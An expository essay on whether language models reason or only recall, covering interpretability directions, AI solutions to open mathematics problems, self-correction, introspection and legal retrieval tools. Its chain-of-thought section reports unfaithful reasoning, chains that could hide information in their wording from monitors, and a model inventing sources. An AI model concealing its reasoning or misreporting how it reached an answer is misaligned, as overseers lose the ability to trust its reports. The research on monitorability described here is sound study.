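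Other researchers can now repeat the work because Anthropic has released software that draws attribution graphs for popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. In 2026 Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model.

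### Whether one direction separates reasoning from recall

Drawing a separate graph for every prompt would be unnecessary if a single measurement could show whether a model was reasoning. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, proposed one. At each layer, a model represents its place in the text as a long list of numbers, h, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers averaged these points over questions that need reasoning and over questions that need memory, then subtracted:

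r = average h for reasoning questions − average h for memory questions

The result, r, is a direction from one group towards the other. In four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, it separated the two groups across several subjects and languages. Moving Llama 3 8B's activity along r, towards reasoning, raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 49.0% to 53.1%. Moving the activity the opposite way raised its accuracy on one test's memory questions from 41.1% to 48.3%. Moving it away from reasoning also lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems, than on the original problems, as we would expect if the model had memorised some of the originals.

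These gains don't establish that r is a switch between reasoning and recall. Hong and colleagues chose which way to push for each kind of question and tuned the strength on sample questions beforehand. In their most striking example, accuracy rose from 0 to 21%, but they had selected 184 questions that the model got wrong, so accuracy couldn't have fallen. For one of the main tests, they used GPT-4o to label which questions needed reasoning.

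*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) examined the idea more closely in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. One direction separated the two groups with hardly any overlap in their scores. But a simple program that looked only at the questions' vocabulary did almost as well. Given a random problem and a random trivia question, it would rank them correctly 99% of the time. The direction may therefore reflect a question's subject and wording. Both studies also took their measurements at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they could not observe how it reached its answer.

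Nabi then measured the direction in a version of the model that had undergone reinforcement learning. A new direction still separated the questions almost perfectly, but the average similarity between the old and new directions was 0.45, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) computes the direction once and keeps it fixed to guide reinforcement learning, on the assumption that a penalty on large changes during training keeps the model's internal geometry largely intact. Nabi shows that this assumption can fail but did not test whether the training method still works when it does. Nabi also did not alter the model's activity to see whether its answers changed.

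Reasoning and recall may not be cleanly separated inside the network. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) uses the phrase "Michael Jordan plays" to describe how a single layer could use the same weights both to combine features and to recall a fact. If models work this way, researchers can't identify reasoning by finding the part of the network that does it.

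## Open mathematical problems as a test of more than recall

An open mathematical problem leaves much less room for recall than most tests of reasoning. If nobody has written down the solution, a model can't repeat it from memory or find it in a document. A lucky guess isn't enough either, because mathematicians want a proof. The steps of a proof are the answer, so mathematicians can check whether they establish the result without knowing whether they match some hidden process inside the model.

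The evidence holds only if the problem really was open and the proof is correct, and each of these assumptions has been wrong at least once.

### The solutions GPT-5 found in October 2025

Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. Weil later deleted the post, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

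In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who ran the search, give the same account as Bloom. They gave GPT-5 each problem marked open and told it to search the internet for a solution. It found published solutions to 10 problems and notable partial results on 10 others. "Open" on the site meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had looked for a published solution and failed to find one.

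This was document retrieval, though GPT-5 did more than match keywords. The solution to one problem appeared in a side comment in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. For another problem, the paper it found answered a slightly different question, and GPT-5 supplied the short argument that connected the two.

The same collection describes a case that is harder to classify. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a type of error-correcting code that had interested them for years. After several faulty attempts, it produced an elegant, correct proof of half the answer, and they worked out the other half. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full result nearly three years earlier, including exactly the proof GPT-5 gave. They concluded that GPT-5 had reproduced Alon's proof without recognising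 its source, but the conversation doesn't rule out that it found the argument independently. A correct proof that looks new is therefore weak evidence of reasoning until someone has searched the literature thoroughly.

### The unit distance conjecture

That doubt is much smaller for a problem that specialists have followed for decades. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. Points spaced 1 unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

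Erdős improved on this by using a longer distance in the grid and then shrinking the whole grid. A grid point has 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². If the grid shrinks to a fifth of its size, those distances become 1, and the count rises to about 6n. Distance 65 gives 36 neighbours and about 18n pairs. With the best choice of distance for each grid, the count reaches

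n^(1 + C/log log n)

for some constant C. As n grows, log log n grows without limit, so the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Although this value is small, it stays fixed as n grows, so for large enough n the new arrangements have more pairs than the grid by any chosen factor.

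In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. Their account begins with Erdős's grid, treating the point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers 5 is not prime, since 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, whose distance from zero is 1, so adding it to any point moves that point by 1 unit. Primes that split this way produce unit steps, and Erdős's construction gets more steps by using more primes, which requires a larger grid.

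The model instead kept the primes fixed and used an infinite sequence of larger number systems, in which the same primes split into more and more factors. Either factor in each pair can be divided by the other, so the number of unit steps grows exponentially.

The numbers in each system form a regular lattice in a space with f complex coordinates. A unit step changes every coordinate by a number of size exactly 1, so if we keep one coordinate and discard the rest, we get points in the ordinary plane that are still 1 unit apart. Suppose, roughly, that each extra coordinate multiplies the number of points by A and the number of usable unit steps from each point by B. Then n = A^f, and each point has about

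B^f = n^(log B / log A)

unit steps. If B is greater than 1, this is a fixed power of n, which the conjecture ruled out. To show that suitable number systems exist, the model used an established theory of infinite "towers" of them, due to Golod and Shafarevich.

Sawin explains why a mathematician might have abandoned this route. Replacing Erdős's number system with any other fixed one gives the same growth, so the choice of system doesn't seem to matter. The gain appears only when the systems keep growing while the region containing the points stays bounded. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had tried to build a counterexample by varying the number system and had considered letting the systems grow this way, but found it a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

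### How many problems, and of what kind

W. T. Gowers, also one of the nine, was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture instead of proving it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

Later results make it hard to attribute AI's success to counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Some of the recent results came from people working with heavy AI assistance, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 by Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and internal Claude models.

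OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 has a similar mix. The company counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples.

### Whether recombining known ideas counts

A sceptic can grant all this and still say that the models only recombined what they had learned. Much about the unit distance proof supports this view. Alon and colleagues trace its crucial ideas to earlier papers by number theorists, and Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine of them would have found the counterexample if they had looked for one together a month earlier. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally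 new".

But mathematicians also recombine known methods. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Roman Sauer repeats the common wisdom that a mathematician has only a few tricks and keeps reusing them. OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems used one of his own tricks, and he called those solutions "deeply creative".

A proof built from known theorems can still be reasoning, because its conclusion depends on its steps and the problem is new. Otherwise, most published proofs would contain no reasoning. Golod and Shafarevich's theory has no obvious connection to points in the plane, so the model had to connect the two and then make the quantities work out. It could have recalled the theorem, but it could have recalled the connection only if someone had already written it down.

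A stricter test could require a new concept or theory. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's construction, and to try a sequence of growing number systems. He guesses that the full series would be fairly short, and shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem. The disproof may therefore be less original, on this measure, than the best human work, although turning a short list of hints into a finished proof still takes a lot of work.

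### Whether large-scale search explains the results

The models may make so many attempts that a few succeed by chance, but Gowers' measure shows that this can explain only solutions that require little insight. If an expert needs k yes-or-no hints to solve a problem, trying every combination takes up to 2^k attempts, which is 1,024 for ten hints and about 10¹⁵ for fifty.

The known costs and computing times don't suggest blind search either. OpenAI said the tokens needed to solve ten major problems in August 2026 cost roughly $2,000 in total, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Leech and colleagues report an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing for each October result. OpenAI also says that almost all of those results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI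 Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). One exception was a major result about the Riemann zeta function, which OpenAI says its standard procedure did not produce.

Systems that search heavily can still use what they learn along the way. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the unit distance problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, it carried forward partial results, objections and failed attempts, and it arrived at the same central construction as OpenAI's model. This kind of search is reasoning under Nwadike and colleagues' definition, in which earlier results determine the next step.

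Wood points out that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9% even with partial solutions included. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. These rates show that models can't reliably solve open problems. But they don't support the claim that models only recall, since recall alone should solve no problem that is truly open.

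### Whether people supplied the ideas

A model's key idea could also come from work it doesn't credit. Wood notes that the original unit distance paper didn't properly cite closely related work. If a person had written the paper, readers would assume the author didn't know that work, but the model was in some sense familiar with it from training. This is a serious complaint about credit, but it counts against reasoning only if the related work contains the decisive step. None of the nine mathematicians identified an earlier paper that used growing number systems to disprove the conjecture.

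Unpublished ideas are harder to trace. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster then said that the company had taken up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, Live Science reported that month. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

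If Buckmaster is right, the Navier–Stokes proof is weaker evidence that a model can choose a method, though it would still show that a model can carry one out. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a list of open problems, counts a problem as "solved by AI" only when AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. It rejected one solution because an author said it would be practically impossible to clearly separate the human and AI contributions.

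### What a proof checker settles

A model can write a convincing but false proof faster than an expert can read it, so many AI results come with a version in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. A program checks that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The program doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the problem people meant to solve, so someone has to read the statement. That can take far less work than checking the whole proof by hand. The zeta function paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines.

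Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the October results had complete Lean proofs. The release also showed why such checks matter. A day after posting its 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing the proofs in some. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he suspected more errors would turn up.

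A checker can only reject bad steps, so the credit for a proof still belongs to the model. But because a checker was used, these successes are poor evidence that models can find their own mistakes without help.

### Correct proofs beside invented facts

A model that can prove theorems can still invent facts. An early version of OpenAI's Astra solved the ten problems in August 2026, yet three months later GPT-6.2 Astra guessed wrongly on most of the AA-Omniscience questions it could not answer. A model can sometimes derive a missing step in a proof from what it already knows, but it cannot derive a stranger's birthday that way. Selection also makes models look more reliable in mathematics. OpenAI could leave out the problems its model failed to solve, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a reference sees whatever it produces.

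Both abilities can appear in a single conversation. Before GPT-5 gave Guruswami and Gopalan its correct proof, it told them that one of them had already asked the question on an online forum and received an answer, neither of which was true. Gowers asked GPT-5 Pro whether a certain set of functions was compact, and it gave a convincing proof that depended on a theorem he didn't know. When he asked for details, it cited a paper that he couldn't find. When he complained, it named another paper, which was real, but gave the wrong authors. As far as he could tell, that paper contained exactly the result he needed.

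## Whether models can check and correct their own answers

A proof checker can reject a bad step in a proof, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no such checker, so the model would have to find its own mistakes. The claim that models cannot reflect on their answers covers four abilities that need separate tests: knowing whether they know an answer, finding an error in it, correcting the error, and truthfully reporting how they reached the answer. Models do much better at some of these than at others.

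### Knowing whether they know

Early language models were bad at judging whether their own answers were right. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that the probabilities T5, BART and GPT-2 gave to their answers poorly matched how often the answers were right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) was more favourable, concluding that models could mostly judge what they knew.

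It used two measures. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to one of its own answers being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it assigns to being able to answer a question correctly. To check P(IK), researchers ask the model the same question many times. If 14 of 20 answers are right, P(IK) should be 70%.

Researchers can score such predictions by calibration error or by AUROC. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% confident on half the questions and gets 70% of those right, and is 60% confident on the other half and gets 50% right, the gaps are 20 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 15 points. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 when confidence is random and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence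 than every wrong one. A model that is always 50% confident and right half the time has no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Newer models can separate right answers from wrong ones to a useful degree, as Gemini 4 Carbon's abstentions and Gemma 3 27B's confidence showed, so the blanket claim is wrong about this ability. But a model can have useful information about its own accuracy without acting on it, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues found in the ten models they tested. The 2022 paper usually measured P(IK) by attaching a small classifier to the model. This method shows that the model contains the information, but not that the model will use it when answering.

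### Asking a model to review its answer

A model that can tell good answers from bad ones should benefit from reviewing its own answers. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review included in its prompt. In one review prompt, the researchers told the model that the answer could be right or wrong and asked it to "report any serious problems you find".

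Earlier studies had reported large gains from such reviews, using a method that relied on the answer key. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains with this method. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Software compared each answer with the key and stopped the process as soon as the answer was right, so a review could never change a right answer to a wrong one, and any request for a review meant that the answer was wrong.

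Random guessing would have done almost as well. Each question has five options, and the method allowed two reviews. Someone who knows the first choice is wrong and guesses twice among the other four has a 50% chance of finding the right one. That would correct half of the 24.2% of questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong and raise its score to 87.9%.

Huang and colleagues then took the answer key away. The table gives accuracy for the first answer, after one review and after two.

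| | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% → 75.1% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 38.1% → 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 91.5% → 89.0% | 82.0% → 79.5% → 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% → 88.0% → 90.0% | 84.0% → 81.5% → 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% → 43.5% → 36.5% | 64.0% → 37.5% → 36.5% |

Every score ended lower than it began. After two reviews, GPT-4 Turbo answered only two or three fewer questions correctly out of 200, which could be chance, but GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell by half after one review. On the arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, and when it did change one, it more often turned a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse.

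Part of the drop in accuracy came from the prompt. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA are plausible, so asking a model to look for problems can push it towards a wrong option. On arithmetic, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when prompted to look for serious problems, but only to 58.0% when prompted to verify the answer and explain.

Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains had nothing to do with self-correction. In one writing task, the review prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked, and review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before review and 75.1 after. Having several copies of a model debate arithmetic problems improved accuracy, to 83.0% with nine responses, but taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

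The paper concludes that models could not properly judge their own reasoning. That conclusion is fair for the four models and the prompts tested, but none of the four was a reasoning model or had been trained specifically for this task.

### Training a model to correct itself

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) started from the same failure. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of competition mathematics problems. After a prompt suggesting that there might be an error, its score fell to 41.4%, because it corrected 4.6% of all its answers but changed 15.8% from right to wrong.

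Even after the model was shown examples of successful corrections, its score still fell by 14 points on the second attempt. When the examples also included right answers that stayed the same, the model learned to change almost nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar result. A model can earn the full reward by giving its best answer at the first attempt and leaving it unchanged, so the reward does not encourage it to learn to correct its answers.

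Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a right second answer and a penalty if its first answers drift from what it would have written before training. This forces any improvement into the second attempt. In the second stage both attempts earn rewards, and the second gets a bonus of

α × (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number. Fixing a mistake earns α, spoiling a right answer costs α, and leaving things as they were earns nothing. Training uses the answer key, but the finished model has to manage without it.

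The trained model got 60.0% at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second, a gain of 4.4 points. Before training, it lost 11.2 points between attempts, so Kumar and colleagues describe this as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Nearly all of the improvement came from changing fewer answers from right to wrong. That share fell by 14.4 points, while the share changed from wrong to right rose by only 1.2. On a programming test, the trained model changed 15.2% of its answers from wrong to right, compared with 7.9% before training, and its score rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts.

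One published example reduces to finding the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. The model first multiplied the numbers to get 192 and gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced 8 with 1, which has the same remainder when divided by 7, got 24, and gave the correct answer, 3. It used a shorter method and did not point out the faulty step, so a model can correct an answer without locating the error.

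### The same mistake in the user's words

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the knowledge, or because it never starts looking for one. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one version of a very easy item, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui begins the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. The model in this example corrected the user's error, but when the error was in its own reply, it stopped without correcting it.

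Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text / accuracy with the error in the user's text).

If a model corrects 80% of a user's errors but only 20% of the same errors in its own text, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that let a researcher write the start of a reply, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

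Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without further training. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the models' training data. The typical answer in the usual training collections contains no words like "Wait" or "However", because people write and prefer polished replies. Text collected from reasoning models contains many such words, with a median of 30 to 170 per example in two of the collections. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of this kind, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%.

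Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. When they continued from an error, several of them most often wrote a word like "Wait" on their own. DeepSeek-V3 recovered from 56.7% of the errors in its own text, and from 90.2% when "Wait" was added. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 90.8% without the added word. So models can find errors in their own text, and reasoning models do it without a prompt. But such words alone are weak evidence that a model will correct itself, since R1-Qwen-7B also wrote that it would double-check its answer about the Krebs cycle, then confirmed the mistake.

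The 64.5% figure covers errors that Tsui wrote or selected, so it doesn't measure how many of their own mistakes models overlook. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and not corrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. The two versions of the test also differ in more than whose mistake it is, because a user's message calls for a reply, while a half-written answer may look finished. Every item contains an error, so the test can't show whether "Wait" also makes models abandon right answers, which was the main problem in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

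### When a second look helps

The newest measurements cover both kinds of change. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review their answers without outside help. One task was to make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false, a problem whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The tests also included BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which consists of expert-level questions. The figures below are shares of the questions in a test.

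| | Right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, formulas | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, formulas | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH (open-ended) | 80.9% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 82.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% |

On the formulas, Haiku corrected about three quarters of its wrong answers and kept every right one, which it could hardly have done without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On the expert questions, it changed more than three quarters of its right answers, so its review wasn't finding errors. Its score still rose slightly because it had so many wrong answers to change.

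Stav and colleagues found the same pattern within BBEH, where review helped more on problem types that two other models had rated as easy to check. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they did not compare review with taking the most common of several answers, so some of the gains may come from the extra attempts. The strongest model gained least on BBEH, perhaps because it had already corrected itself in its chain of thought.

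Models can therefore correct themselves when they can check the answer, so the claim in Huang and colleagues' title is no longer true in general. When checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, as with an obscure fact, the model's review is little better than another guess.

### Whether models can detect changes inside themselves

A model needs some access to its internal processes to report truthfully how it reached an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added two numbers, which shows that a model can explain itself fluently without that access. Asking it more questions wouldn't establish whether it has access, because it could imitate the many descriptions of people's thoughts in its training text.

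*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study that first appeared in October 2025, gets around this by adding a known concept to a model's internal activity and asking about it. To represent the concept, Lindsey recorded the model's activity when it was asked to talk about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it, added the concept to its activity at one layer, and asked whether it detected anything. An answer counted as a success only if the model said yes and named the concept. It also had to report the injection before writing the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own output.

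Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Injections did not make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Some of its failures were odd. With "ocean" injected, for example, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

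In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", as Opus 4.1's reply and then asked the model whether the word was intentional. The model answered that it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity before that reply, the model instead answered that the word was intentional. Its answer must therefore have depended partly on its earlier internal activity and not just on the text.

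Other researchers have reproduced the detection result in open models, but the models' ability to name the injected concept looks weaker. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of trials and Llama in 31.7%, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials respectively. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time, and about three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. Some of the detections are also doubtful, because at one setting Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injections more often than that.

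In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether models even detect that a concept was injected. In Lindsey's design, only the trials with an injection contain anything odd, so a model could pass by noticing any oddity, without recognizing that its activity had been altered. Singh and colleagues added trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these as injections. Both models still failed to tell altered prompts from injections when "the text was manipulated" was one of the possible answers. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude model that Lindsey used.

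*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change counts as introspection, provided that the model's report depends on the change through an internal route and the change isn't just directly influencing the model's words. Singh and colleagues also require evidence that the model represents the state as its own. They agree that the original results show a response to the injection, so the dispute is largely about what should count as introspection.

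The detection of injections seems to be more than a bias towards saying yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that in Gemma 3 27B one group of features promotes the answer "no" by default, and other features suppress that group when they detect a disturbance. Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal to answer questions about unfamiliar people works similarly. Before the later stages of training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Afterwards the false alarms disappeared. When the researchers removed the model's tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose to 7.3%. Training had apparently made the model deny having internal states, which hid some of what it could detect.

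Smaller models seem unable to report changes in their own internal activity. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activity of eight open models with up to 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). The information was still present in the two models where Ferrara tested for it, since a simple classifier reading the same activity detected the alteration with 75% to 96% accuracy. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer but was less confident in it after an alteration (AUROC 0.647).

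Some large models thus have a little access to their own states, so it is wrong to claim that they have none. But detecting a disturbance in those states is a much more limited ability than explaining how they worked out an answer.

### Whether a chain of thought admits what drove the answer

A more practical test checks whether a model mentions a hint that changed its answer. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that points to option B. They keep only the cases where the hint made the model switch to B, then count how often its chain of thought mentions the hint.

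*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the best-known results. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer always came first. The models picked up the pattern and chose the first option, but gave other reasons for their choice. In later tests, models given hints acknowledged using them in only a minority of their chains of thought.

Newer figures are higher but depend heavily on the grading method. *Lie to Me* (2026) graded reasoning models' chains of thought with two automatic methods. By one method, 69.7% of the chains acknowledged the hint, and by the other, 82.6% did. The results differed most for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. The chains also acknowledged hints more often than the final answers did.

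*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint can still be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A hint might prompt a model to look harder at the suggested option and find a real argument for it. That argument would then be part of the reason for the answer, even if the model never mentioned the hint. A mention also doesn't prove that the hint influenced the answer, since the model may only be comparing the hint with an answer it had already reached. Counting mentions therefore measures how openly a model reports one influence, not whether its whole chain is faithful.

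*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways a chain of thought can mislead. It may justify an answer the model had already reached. The model may need the extra computation that writing the chain allows, while the words reflect none of it. Or the chain may hide information in its choice of words. No single test covers all three. Hints can expose the first. To test for the second, researchers alter or remove steps and check whether the answer gets worse. To test for the third, they paraphrase the chain, which should make no difference unless the exact wording mattered.

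*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research which found that chains of thought tend to reflect how a model reached its answer more accurately when the model needs them to solve the problem. On easier questions, a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

The sceptics have a stronger case on truthful reporting than on the other three abilities. Models often report what influenced their answers, but a reader can't tell from the text alone when they have left something out. More capable models are not always better at this. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's audits keep finding unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in its more powerful models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios, and that the model could complete many more tasks without a chain of thought.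 If chains of thought are most truthful when a model depends on them, the ability to do more without them may make them even less faithful.

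## Document retrieval in legal research tools

When a model can't recall a fact, reviewing its own answer is little better than guessing again, so developers often give it documents to work from. Law was an early market for this approach. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and legal publishers soon began selling retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) tools that search real statutes and court opinions. Some publishers advertised these tools as avoiding hallucinations altogether. Retrieval helps, but the model still has to interpret the documents correctly and determine whether they apply.

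### How a RAG system answers a question

Suppose a lawyer asks, "When does the undue burden standard apply in abortion cases?" In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court ruled that states could not place an undue burden on abortion before a fetus was viable. The Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). The right answer is that the standard no longer applies under the federal Constitution and courts now use a more lenient test, rational basis review.

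Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages, because opinions are long and only part of each will be relevant. Splitting can separate a statement from its qualification. For example, one passage may set out the *Casey* test, while the sentence explaining that *Dobbs* ended it is in the next.

An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. The same model turns the question into a vector, q, and the software compares it with each passage's vector, d. A common measure is

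similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The vectors mostly capture what a passage is about and may not reflect whether it is still good law. An opinion from 2005 that applies the undue burden standard could match the question better than one from 2023 that explains why the standard is gone.

The search returns the closest matches, which are often combined with the results of a keyword search. Many systems then rank these results again and keep only the top few. If the system keeps ten passages and the one from *Dobbs* ranks eleventh, the model never receives it.

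Next, software puts the chosen passages into the prompt with the question and tells the model to answer from them. The model may overlook the relevant passage or misread it. It may also answer from its training data instead, which includes thirty years of writing that treats *Casey* as the law.

Finally, the model cites its sources, or other software adds the citations afterwards. A link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence it is attached to.

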